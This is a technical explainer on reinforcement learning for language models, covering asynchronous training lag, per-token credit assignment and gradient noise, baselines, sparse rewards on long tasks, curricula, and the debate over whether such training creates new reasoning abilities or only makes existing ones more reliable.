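The ByteDance figure comes from a run that Hu and colleagues describe, which took 11 days to make 385 updates on 128 GPUs.

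Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 to build whole software repositories from written descriptions. Episodes averaged about 700,000 tokens, including text the model read. For 61% of the tasks, the slowest of 16 attempts took at least four hours. The run used about 25,000 episodes to make 48 updates in 75 hours. It raised the model's score on a test of such tasks from 52.5% to 58.5%. A few dozen updates can therefore produce a clear gain if each uses hundreds of episodes.

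Episodes in the same batch also differ greatly in length, and a system that waits for all of them takes as long as the slowest one. In one measurement in *EfficientRollout* (2026), half of the answers were finished after 13 seconds and 99% after 30, but the whole batch took 88. The system spent the last two thirds of that time finishing 1% of the answers, with most of its hardware nearly idle.

Better scheduling recovers some of the compute and time lost waiting for long answers. *Olmo 3* uses continuous batching, which starts a new answer as soon as another ends. Its answers averaged 14,628 tokens under a limit of 32,000, and the report estimates that waiting for whole batches would have wasted up to 54% of the compute. *TAILROLL* (2026) cut the time for a full training step from 52 minutes to 41 by handling the longest answers better. Neither method shortens the longest answer, so an update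 that needs it still has to wait.

### Training on outdated answers

Alibaba's run updated the model every 1.6 hours, but many of its episodes lasted over four hours, so some episodes must have come from an earlier version of the model. In asynchronous training, some GPUs keep generating answers while others train the model on finished ones. The lag is the number of updates between the version that generated an answer and the version that learns from it. Some systems, such as *INTELLECT-3* (2025), replace the model's parameters in the middle of an answer, so different parts of the answer come from different versions.

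Overlapping writing and training can save a lot of time. Gholipour and colleagues list a 2.77-fold increase in throughput for one asynchronous system, AReaL, and a 10.7-fold speed-up per step for another, LlamaRL, on a model with 405 billion parameters. But overlapping the two jobs does not always help. In Alibaba's experiment, 48 updates took 135 hours with a fixed division of GPUs between writing and training, and 91 hours when all the GPUs switched back and forth. The run that moved GPUs between the two jobs in small groups as demand changed took 75 hours.

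Lag also raises the limit on the number of updates. If an answer may be up to k updates old, k + 1 updates fit into the time one episode takes. With a maximum lag of 8, the month of million-token episodes would allow about 1,170 updates instead of 130.

The policy-gradient formula averages over answers from the current model. An older version writes some answers too often and others too rarely, so averaging over its answers gives a slightly wrong update direction. In principle, the algorithm can correct this by weighting each answer by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But small differences between the models multiply over a long answer. If the new model gives every token a probability 0.1% higher, a 10,000-token answer gets a weight of 1.001 to the power of 10,000, or about 22,000, and outweighs the rest of the batch. Algorithms therefore usually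 weight tokens separately and cap the weights, which keeps the update stable but corrects only part of the error.

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much lag plain GRPO tolerates when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Training was stable with no lag. It collapsed at around update 220 with a lag of 8 updates, around 150 with a lag of 16, and around 130 with a lag of 32, and none of these runs recovered. Before each collapse, successive updates had begun to push the model in similar directions, whereas without lag their directions were almost unrelated. Outdated answers seem to repeat the same error from one update to the next, so the error builds up. Weakening the part of each update that pointed the same way as the previous one made training stable even at high lag.

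Smaller steps also help, but they cancel much of the gain from asynchronous training. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how many updates passed before the GPUs that write answers received the new parameters. The largest stable learning rate, which sets the size of each step, fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. At that limit, nine updates on outdated answers would move the model about as far as one update on fresh answers. Many runs take smaller steps than the limit allows, so they can tolerate some lag without lowering the learning rate. Lowering it can also merely postpone a collapse, so a short test may miss the problem.

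These experiments used small models and GRPO without special corrections. Khatri and colleagues, who immediately sent new parameters to the GPUs that write answers, found that a maximum lag of 8 worked best. The software that writes answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities even from identical parameters, and Khatri and colleagues' results show that this kind of training is sensitive to such small mismatches. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated final pass rate of their initial method from 52% to 61%.

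Limits on lag affect the longest episodes most. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open models, describes a system that allows a maximum lag of five updates and discards any episode containing an older token. An episode that lasts through more than five updates is therefore thrown away, its computation is wasted, and the model learns only from shorter ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls this wasteful. Its system keeps a long episode if enough of its tokens are recent, but excludes the outdated tokens at the beginning from the update. The final reward then trains the model only on the later part of the episode, even if the decision that determined the result came near the start.

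## Why one reward does not show which tokens mattered

Credit assignment means working out which choices caused an episode's result. For language models, a token's credit can be defined exactly as how much it raises or lowers the model's chance of eventually succeeding, given the answer so far.

Answer C to the square-root problem reached the right quadratic equation and then wrongly added both roots. If the model's pass rate on the problem is 0.25, writing down the quadratic might have raised its chance of success to 0.8, and adding the roots cut it to 0. The credit is then +0.55 for the algebra and −0.8 for the mistake, for a total of −0.25. Credits always add up to the reward minus the initial pass rate, because each change starts where the previous one ended.

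That total is also the advantage, if the algorithm subtracts only the expected reward. The policy-gradient update therefore gives each of the 14,000 tokens in answer C a weight of −0.25, the total for the whole answer. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that a single reward for the whole answer is enough to estimate the gradient without systematic error. But any one update is mostly random error, and the error grows with the length of the answer.

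### How the noise builds up

The update adds up one term per token, A × ∇log p(token), where A is the advantage. If a token does not affect the result, its term averages to zero, because the average advantage is the same whatever the model writes at that position, and ∇log p averages to zero over the model's possible choices. But in a single episode the term is not zero, so the update makes the irrelevant choice more likely if the episode succeeded and less likely if it failed.

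Variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its own average, measures this noise. For an irrelevant token it is a product of two factors:

variance of one term = average of A² × average of ‖∇log p‖²

Here ‖∇log p‖ is the length of the gradient. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes a similar split for language agents and points out that rare actions can make the gradient factor extremely large. If the terms of different tokens are uncorrelated, their variances add up. With T irrelevant tokens of variance v each, and an average over N episodes, the result is:

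noise variance = T × v / N

Irrelevant tokens add nothing to the useful part of the update. If they double the length of an episode, the algorithm needs about twice as many episodes for an equally accurate update. Each episode also takes at least twice as much computation to generate, so total computation increases at least fourfold.

The terms of real tokens can be correlated. *COPC* (2026) gives the exact variance as the sum of the tokens' variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs of tokens. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that, even with these correlations, the variance grows at most in proportion to length if the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the average squared gradient of each token stays below a fixed bound.

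*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. The factor of 100 is right for the variance, and therefore for the number of episodes needed. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows only tenfold.

### An example with 10,001 coin flips

Suppose an episode consists of T coin flips. The model controls each coin through a separate parameter θ, which sets the probability of heads to 1/(1 + e^−θ). All the coins start fair. The reward depends only on the first flip, and is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

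The expected reward is 1/2, so the advantage is +1/2 after a success and −1/2 after a failure. For a fair coin, ∇log p is +1/2 for heads and −1/2 for tails. The first coin's term is +1/4 in every episode, since heads gives (1/2) × (1/2) and tails gives (−1/2) × (−1/2). Every other coin's term is +1/4 if its flip matches the first and −1/4 if it does not, and each happens half the time.

The true gradient is thus 1/4 for the first coin and 0 for the rest. After N episodes, the estimate for the first coin is still exactly 1/4, while the estimate for each other coin is a random number whose square averages 1/(16N). The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is the first coin's entry divided by the length of the whole estimate:

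cosine ≈ (1/4) / √(1/16 + (T − 1)/(16N)) = 1/√(1 + (T − 1)/N)

With T = 10,001, this gives:

| Episodes | Cosine with the true gradient | Share of the squared length that is signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.995 | 99% |

For a small step of fixed length, the expected gain in reward is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient. A step based on 100 episodes therefore yields only a tenth of the gain from an equally long step along the true gradient.

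### Fourteen episodes are enough in principle

Another learner gets the same episodes and is told that exactly one coin matters and that heads on that coin wins, but not which coin it is. It starts with 10,001 candidates. After a success it rules out every coin that came up tails, and after a failure every coin that came up heads. An irrelevant coin survives each episode with probability one half, so each episode rules out about half of the remaining candidates.

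If the learner could choose the flips, 14 episodes would always be enough, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which is more than the 10,001 coins. With random flips, an average of 0.6 wrong candidates remain after 14 episodes and 0.01 after 20. There is little room to improve on this, because picking out one coin among 10,001 takes log₂ 10,001, or 13.3 bits, and each reward carries one bit.

The policy gradient needs 10,000 episodes before signal makes up half of its update, about 700 times as many. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the estimator, the formula that turns episodes into an update. After 20 episodes, the first coin is almost certainly the only one whose entry in the averaged estimate is exactly 1/4, which is enough to identify it as the coin that matters. But the algorithm moves all 10,001 parameters in proportion to their entries, and the many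 small random entries together outweigh the correct one.

Training on final rewards is therefore inefficient for two reasons. The reward carries little information, which limits every algorithm, and the policy gradient wastes most of that information. Ord's estimate of bits per token covers only the first. Better algorithms can reduce the waste, though not for every task. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that some tasks require exponentially more episodes with final rewards than with step-by-step rewards, whatever the algorithm.

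Evolution strategies, which *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies to language agents, make one random change to the model's parameters before each episode and then favour the changes that led to high rewards. Because there is only one random change per episode, this method lacks the noise term that grows with the number of actions. Its noise grows with the number of parameters instead, so it would have no advantage in the coin-flip example, where each coin has its own parameter.

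### What a baseline fixes

The algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward to get the advantage. This removes the noise from the general level of the rewards. It doesn't change the average update, because a constant times ∇log p averages to zero.

Suppose the verifier in the coin-flip example gave a reward of 101 for a success and 100 for a failure. Without a baseline, every episode would strongly reinforce all of its flips, and the average squared weight would be about 10,100. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 reduces this to 0.25, so the algorithm needs about 1/40,000 as many episodes.

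With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline helps much less. At a pass rate of p, the average squared weight is p without a baseline and p(1 − p) with one. The baseline therefore removes 90% of the noise from irrelevant tokens at a pass rate of 0.9, 50% at 0.5, and only 10% at 0.1. The remaining noise comes from the luck of the individual episode, which still multiplies every token equally. The figure of 10,000 episodes in the coin-flip example already assumes a perfect baseline.

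*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the expected reward as the baseline that minimises variance. This is true only if right and wrong answers have the same average energy, which is the squared length of an answer's summed gradient, Σ∇log p. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the general formula, which weights each answer's reward by its energy. If half the answers are right and the wrong ones have three times the energy, the best baseline is 0.25, and using it instead of the expected reward of 0.5 reduces the noise by a quarter.

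Li and colleagues go further and calculate a separate baseline for each position in the answer, based on the energy up to that point. In their experiments on maths problems, four answers per question worked about as well as 32, and training used about two thirds fewer tokens. The verifier was no more informative than before, so the saving must come from a better estimator. But all the answers in a group share the same baseline at each position, so the baseline can't show whether a particular step was good. Judging a step requires an estimate of the chance of success from each point, which a learned value network can provide.

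### Measurements of noise and length

In *VL Norm* (2025), He, Luo and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 128 answers to one maths problem. They calculated each answer's gradient for part of the last layer and measured its squared distance from the average of all 128. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length, as the formula predicts. They then gave long answers less weight. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that had previously taken 1,000.

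Li and colleagues found that an answer's length was a poor guide to its gradient energy. Answers of equal length differed widely in energy, and among answers to the same question, longer ones had less. This conflicts with the result from He and colleagues, who calculated the actual gradients, whereas Li and colleagues estimated them from token probabilities.

By this estimate, a long answer made up mostly of predictable tokens can be less noisy than a short one full of uncertain choices. Each token adds 1 − Σp² to the estimate on average, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all tokens in the vocabulary. A choice between two equally likely tokens adds 0.5, while a choice that is 99% certain adds about 0.02.

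Wei and colleagues made more precise measurements on simulated robots, where episodes take so little compute that they could run two million of them for a reference gradient. They calculated the noise scale, which is the number of episodes at which noise and signal are equal. (In the coin-flip example it is T − 1, or 10,000.) When episodes grew 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose 28-fold for a running robot (from 144 to 4,032) and 41-fold for a pendulum (from 13 to 533). The cosines they measured closely followed a formula of the same form as the coin-flip formula. They did not repeat these gradient measurements on language models.

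*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports that when a small language model learned household tasks in a text-based game, training reinforced a correct action when later actions went well and penalised the same action when they went badly. These opposing updates mostly cancelled, leaving less than 20% of the gradient. The model's success rate was 76.7% on the shortest tasks and 53.5% on the longest, though longer tasks are probably also harder in other ways.

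Noisier updates can slow training by much less than the drop in their signal-to-noise ratio. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, built a game in which a few choices of door decide the result, and added routine steps between them that have no effect. They compared updates that use one advantage per episode with updates that credit each step separately. Separate credit had 2.3 times the signal-to-noise ratio without routine steps, and 17.4 times with 50 routine steps per decision. Training with one advantage per episode took about the same number of training steps as separate credit without routine steps, and only about twice as many with 50 per decision. One reason may be that the training experiment had to estimate each step's credit from extra trial runs, while the noise measurement used exact values.

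### How few tokens carry the useful update

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the model's uncertainty at each of about a million tokens in answers to AIME problems. Their measure was entropy with natural logarithms, which gives a fair coin flip a score of 0.69. Over half the tokens scored below 0.01, and only 20% scored above 0.67. The least certain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can branch. Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens. The most certain tokens were mainly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

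They then trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but used only the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each update. The table gives the accuracy on AIME problems in per cent:

| Model size | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| 14 billion | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| 32 billion | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

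Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse, so most of the useful update comes from a minority of tokens. It is less clear that noise from the majority held the larger models back, since highly predictable tokens add little noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models improved because they explored a wider range of solutions. The 32-billion-parameter model also wrote longer answers, about 12,200 tokens on AIME 2024 instead of 9,600, which may have helped.

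*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter model's next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. With DAPO, the probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions, and with a more conservative method at more than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. Every reinforcement learning update had applied an advantage to all the tokens in an answer, so the small overall change fits the prediction that irrelevant terms largely cancel out. Predictable tokens would also have changed little because their gradients are small.

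The team then generated answers to AIME 2024 problems with the original model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing 7.8% of the tokens, about 280 per answer, raised accuracy from 8% to 44%, roughly the trained model's level. In the opposite test, about 170 tokens from the original model were enough to lower the trained model's accuracy to 8%.

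Many of the replaced tokens would have looked interchangeable to a human reader. Some were not forking tokens, because DAPO also changed choices the original model had been confident about. An algorithm that trains only on uncertain tokens could miss these. The team could find the decisive positions only by comparing the original model with the finished one, which does not exist during training.

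### Where the coin-flip example fails

Only one choice matters in the example, while hundreds of tokens may matter in a real answer. Having more tokens that matter does not make the update less noisy. Suppose success required a majority of heads among all 10,001 flips, so that every flip counted. After 10,000 episodes, the cosine would be 0.62, slightly worse than the 0.71 for a single decisive flip, because each flip's effect is tiny and obscured by the randomness of the others. Pernot and Retault conclude that the share of decisions that matter, more than length itself, determines how inefficient it is to use one advantage per episode. Their analysis adds routine steps to a fixed number of decisions, so it does not cover tasks in which the number of decisions also grows.

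The learner that needed only 14 episodes also had an unrealistic advantage, because the coins were the same in every episode. In real answers, the 500th token may be part of a factorisation in one attempt and part of a check of the result in the next, so there is no fixed list of candidates to eliminate. The algorithm also isn't given the number of choices that matter.

A language model differs from the coin example mainly in that it uses the same parameters for every token. When each coin has its own parameter, the noise is fairly harmless because it changes the parameters of coins that don't affect the reward, while the first coin's parameter moves in the right direction in every update. The noise does harm only by taking up part of the step's length, which leaves less for the first coin's parameter.

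If all 10,001 coins share one parameter, its true gradient is still 1/4, since only the first coin affects the reward. But the estimate of that gradient now also includes the irrelevant terms from the other 10,000 coins. In one episode, these terms typically sum to about 25 in size, 100 times the true gradient. Averaged over 100 episodes, their sum is still about 2.5, and the update moves the parameter the wrong way about 46% of the time. With 10,000 episodes, it still does so about 16% of the time.

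Real models lie between these extremes, with billions of parameters that each affect many tokens. Sharing parameters also has a benefit missing from the example, which is that the model does not have to learn every decision separately. If it learns from one problem to check its roots after squaring an equation, the same change can help with other equations.

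## What happens when the model almost never succeeds

In the coin-flip example, half of all episodes succeeded. On a long task, a model may fail almost every time, so the algorithm has hardly any successes to reinforce.

### How length lowers the pass rate

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of each other, the pass rate is qⁿ. For q = 0.99:

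| Steps | Pass rate | Attempts per success | Groups of 16 that teach GRPO nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 | under 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 152 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 23,000 | 99.9% |

In the useless groups, every answer is right at 10 steps, and every answer is wrong at 500 and 1,000 steps. At 100 tokens per step, the model has to write about 2.3 billion tokens to solve the 1,000-step task once.

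Some policy-gradient methods do learn from a group of failed attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) uses rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the group's average, so every wrong answer becomes less likely even if no answer was right. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer.) The update shifts probability from the wrong answers to other answers, but it contains no information about which of those are correct.

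A small change in q has a large effect on how long a task the model can handle. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the length at which the pass rate drops to one half, which is ln 0.5 / ln q. This is 69 steps for q = 0.99 and 693 steps for q = 0.999, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle tasks about ten times as long.

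### Do mistakes really compound like this?

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues call both assumptions simplifications and tested the first. They gave models a list that paired each word with a number, then sent one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the accuracy of even the best of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that answered without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

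Accuracy per turn fell during the task. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, so mistakes made new mistakes more likely. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not. GPT-5, the best of those tested in 2025, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. By the formula, a model needs a step accuracy of about 99.97% to succeed half the time at that length.

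*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports similar clustering in reasoning traces, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a mistake. Clustering slightly raises the chance of a run with no mistakes. The average error rate is about 3.3% per step, so if mistakes were independent, 3.5% of 100-step runs would have none. With clustering, the figure is 4.3%, because only the 3.1% rate applies until the first mistake. Clustering hurts runs that could still have recovered from a mistake, because it makes another one more likely.

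If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. The pass rate on a 1,000-step task then rises from 0.00004 to 0.37.

How often models manage this is less clear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model did the annotation, and the sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a widely cited study that found models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and several later papers that report they can under narrower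 conditions. In one comparison that the survey cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder.

Measured success rates fit the formula only roughly as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 episodes by ten agents. One Qwen model solved 75.8% of short tasks. Raising that rate to the fourth power predicts 33% on tasks four times as long, but the model solved 22.2%. The average over all ten agents fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts a fall to 34%, or somewhat higher after accounting for differences between the models. On the longest tasks the average was 52.1%, and the three strongest models still solved at least 79%.

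The predicted pass rate also depends on what n counts. Most tokens in a 10,000-token answer are nearly certain, so they add little chance of failure. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes separate error rates for a small number of key decisions and for everything else. If only 50 decisions matter and the model gets each right with probability 0.99, the pass rate is 0.61, however many routine tokens lie between them. The formula therefore exaggerates the effect of length, but the pass rate still falls quickly as a task requires more decisions, unless the model can repair its mistakes.

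### The useful range of pass rates

On Patel's logarithmic scale for pass rates, every tenfold improvement covers the same distance. A model that starts with one success in 100,000 attempts needs five tenfold improvements to reach a 100% pass rate, so going from 10% to 100% is only the last fifth of the distance.

When the pass rate is between about 4% and 96%, at least half of all groups of 16 answers contain both right and wrong answers. This range covers 92% of an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, but 27% of a logarithmic scale from one in 100,000 to 100%.

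A model's pass rate can rise quickly from near zero if its individual steps improve. On the 1,000-step task, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.3% raises the pass rate from 0.00004 to 0.05, more than a thousandfold. But training on that task can hardly produce this improvement, because almost every reward is 0. A 100-step version of the task has a pass rate of 0.37 even at the 1% error rate. The main idea behind the remedies for low pass rates is to have the model learn from something easier until it begins to succeed at the hard task.

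When the pass rate is near 100%, the difficulty is that failures are rare. At a pass rate of 99%, 85% of groups of 16 attempts are entirely correct, and at 99.9% the figure is 98%. A company that wants to go beyond 99.9% needs about 1,000 attempts to see one mistake. It can make failures more common by making the task longer. If 100 such problems count as one task and every answer has to be right, a model with 99% accuracy on each problem has a pass rate of 37%. However, the update is noisier because one reward now covers 100 solutions.

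More training on problems a model already solves can also be wasted. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 maths problems, making 20 passes through them with eight answers per problem in each pass. Problems with at least seven right answers out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems still rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%.

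### Dropping problems that teach little

A simple remedy, used by DAPO, the GRPO variant from the experiments on forking tokens, is to leave out groups in which all answers got the same reward. This keeps every batch full of useful groups, but the model has to generate a group's answers before the filter can check their rewards. At a pass rate of 0.0066, the model generates ten groups for every one that the filter keeps. Filtering therefore saves computation in training but not in generation, which often uses more.

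Chen and colleagues measured a different filter, which removed problems with six or more right answers out of eight but kept those with none. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts:

| Test | One attempt, all problems | One attempt, filtered | 256 attempts, before training | 256 attempts, all problems | 256 attempts, filtered |
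|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.5 | 73.6 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.5 | 37.9 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| MinervaMath | 38.9 | 35.0 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 80.8 |

The filter preserved the ability to solve nearly all the problems that the original model could solve with many attempts, but it reduced accuracy on a single attempt by up to four percentage points.

### Starting with easier tasks

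Training a model on single steps can help it solve problems with several steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, invented four algebraic systems so that models could not have seen them in pretraining. They used GRPO to train models on single operations only and tested them on expressions with two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 0.3 to 0.7, its pass rate on a five-step problem rises from 0.0024 to 0.17. Some individual skills got worse, however, because the training rewards only the average across skills.

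Another way to make a long task easier is to start the model partway through a correct solution. If it is given the first 900 of 1,000 steps, it has only 100 left to complete, and its pass rate is 0.37. As the model improves, the starting point moves back towards the first step. This method is called a reverse curriculum. It requires a correct solution to every training problem, but the model still learns from its own attempts at the remaining steps.

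In self-play, the difficulty adjusts automatically. When a program plays Go against a copy of itself, each side wins about half the time, and the opponent improves along with the learner. Patel cites this as a reason self-play succeeds in games. A maths problem has no opponent, so the method does not transfer directly. One adaptation has a second model set problems of the right difficulty, but this works only if something can still check the answers.

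Demonstrations help even when the pass rate is practically zero, because they provide a target at every token. In mid-training, before reinforcement learning begins, a company continues next-token prediction on texts that resemble the behaviour it wants, such as records of agents using tools. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a much smaller scale in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find those at the edge of its ability. A stronger model then supplied solutions to 20 of these problems: ten that had taken the model being trained slightly more than 32 attempts, and ten just beyond the 256-attempt limit. They used SFT to train the model on those solutions, then GRPO to train it on problems of suitable difficulty.

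Cai and colleagues repeated the cycle three times with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of test problems that a model solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain came from combining about 60 demonstrations with a careful choice of problems, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

### The theory of automatic curricula

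Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, prove how much a model can save by choosing its own training problems. They assume that the starting model gives the correct solution to each problem a probability of at least 1/C, so it needs up to about C attempts for one success. To reach an error rate of ε, training takes about d/ε problems, where d measures how varied the possible models are. The number of attempts, leaving out logarithmic factors, is then:

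without a curriculum: C × d/ε

with an automatic curriculum: C × d + d/ε

With C = 1,000 and a target error rate of 1%, this is 100,000d attempts without a curriculum and 1,100d with one, about 99% fewer.

The algorithm trains a series of models, each mainly on the problems that earlier ones get wrong, and combines their answers by vote. Each model needs only moderate accuracy, so about d problems are enough to train it, and only these problems require C attempts each. The d/ε term comes from finding the problems that the vote still gets wrong. A weak starting model therefore adds a nearly fixed number of attempts at the beginning, instead of multiplying the attempts needed for every later improvement by C.

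The proof assumes deterministic models, one correct answer per problem and a verifier that is always right. Rajaraman and colleagues regard DAPO's filter as a rough version of their method, but their algorithm trains in batches, while GRPO updates the model continuously. Their algorithm also drops problems that the starting model almost never solves.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), by the same team, splits those problems into shorter blocks. The task is to follow a computation of T steps, each of which turns the current state into the next. The starting model succeeds fairly often on blocks of B steps but almost never on all T. For example, if it gets a 10-step block right half the time, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. The algorithm trains the model on blocks, then joins them together. The extra training needed to make up for the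 model's initial weakness then depends on its success rate on one block and grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

Joining blocks requires high accuracy on each one. With 100 blocks, the error per block has to stay below 0.25% to keep the total error below 25%, and the algorithm achieves this with the same voting method. The algorithm also needs a verifier that can check the state at the end of any block, whereas a typical final reward covers only the end of the whole task. The current state also has to contain everything that later steps depend on. A long arithmetic calculation meets this condition, but a software project often does not.

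The help from easier tasks is also limited. A learner that knows nothing about a k-bit answer and can only submit complete answers for checking needs up to 2ᵏ − 1 checks to be certain of it, or 1,023 for ten bits. Yueksel (2026) proves in *Verification with Transfer* that each bit of information from related tasks can at best halve the number of checks. Doing all the easier tasks first, as a curriculum does, loses nothing if those tasks are fixed in advance, the verifier is exact and the only concern is a maximum number of attempts. If the verifier sometimes makes mistakes, switching between easy and hard tasks can work far better.

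### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If the algorithm can reinforce only answers that the model already writes, it may merely make existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on maths, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the original models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

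A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Before training, a model has pass rates of 0.2 and 0.02 on two problems. Training raises the first to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.0005. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 56%.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the original models' success. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest primary-school maths problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems the original model had solved. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version at every k.

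In their reply, Chen and colleagues argue that pass@256 will inevitably make this kind of training look bad. A problem with a pass rate of 1/8 already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so further training on it cannot raise the score. It can, however, reduce the variety of answers and thereby lower the score on other problems. Nearly all updates in ordinary training come from such problems. They then tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. The model became able to solve some of these during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total hid the gains.

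Chance may account for some of the newly solved problems, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second experiment is more convincing because Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no right answer in eight attempts, and pass@256 still rose above the original model's level on difficult tests. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the trained model matched the original or beat it by less than half a percentage point.

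Other results from 2026 also do not always reproduce Yue and colleagues' crossing curves. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on primary-school maths. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta still conclude that training only made existing knowledge easier to reach, partly because simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity got no better at detecting reasoning mistakes. The rise in pass@256 is compatible with either view, because training may have raised the success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in fifty.

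Much of the dispute depends on how many failed attempts it takes to show that a model can't solve a problem. Wang, Li and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if its pass rate is below about 0.02, and on that definition, their single-step training created new abilities. But a model with a pass rate of 0.0024 has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 99% chance in 2,048, so someone who samples 2,048 answers would say that the model already had the ability before training.

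Higher reliability matters most to a user who gets one answer and cannot check it. Systems that generate many answers and test them depend more on pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that a better pass@1 can hide the fact that a model no longer solves exactly the problems where repeated attempts help. It recommends reporting which problems the model gained and lost, as well as the final score.

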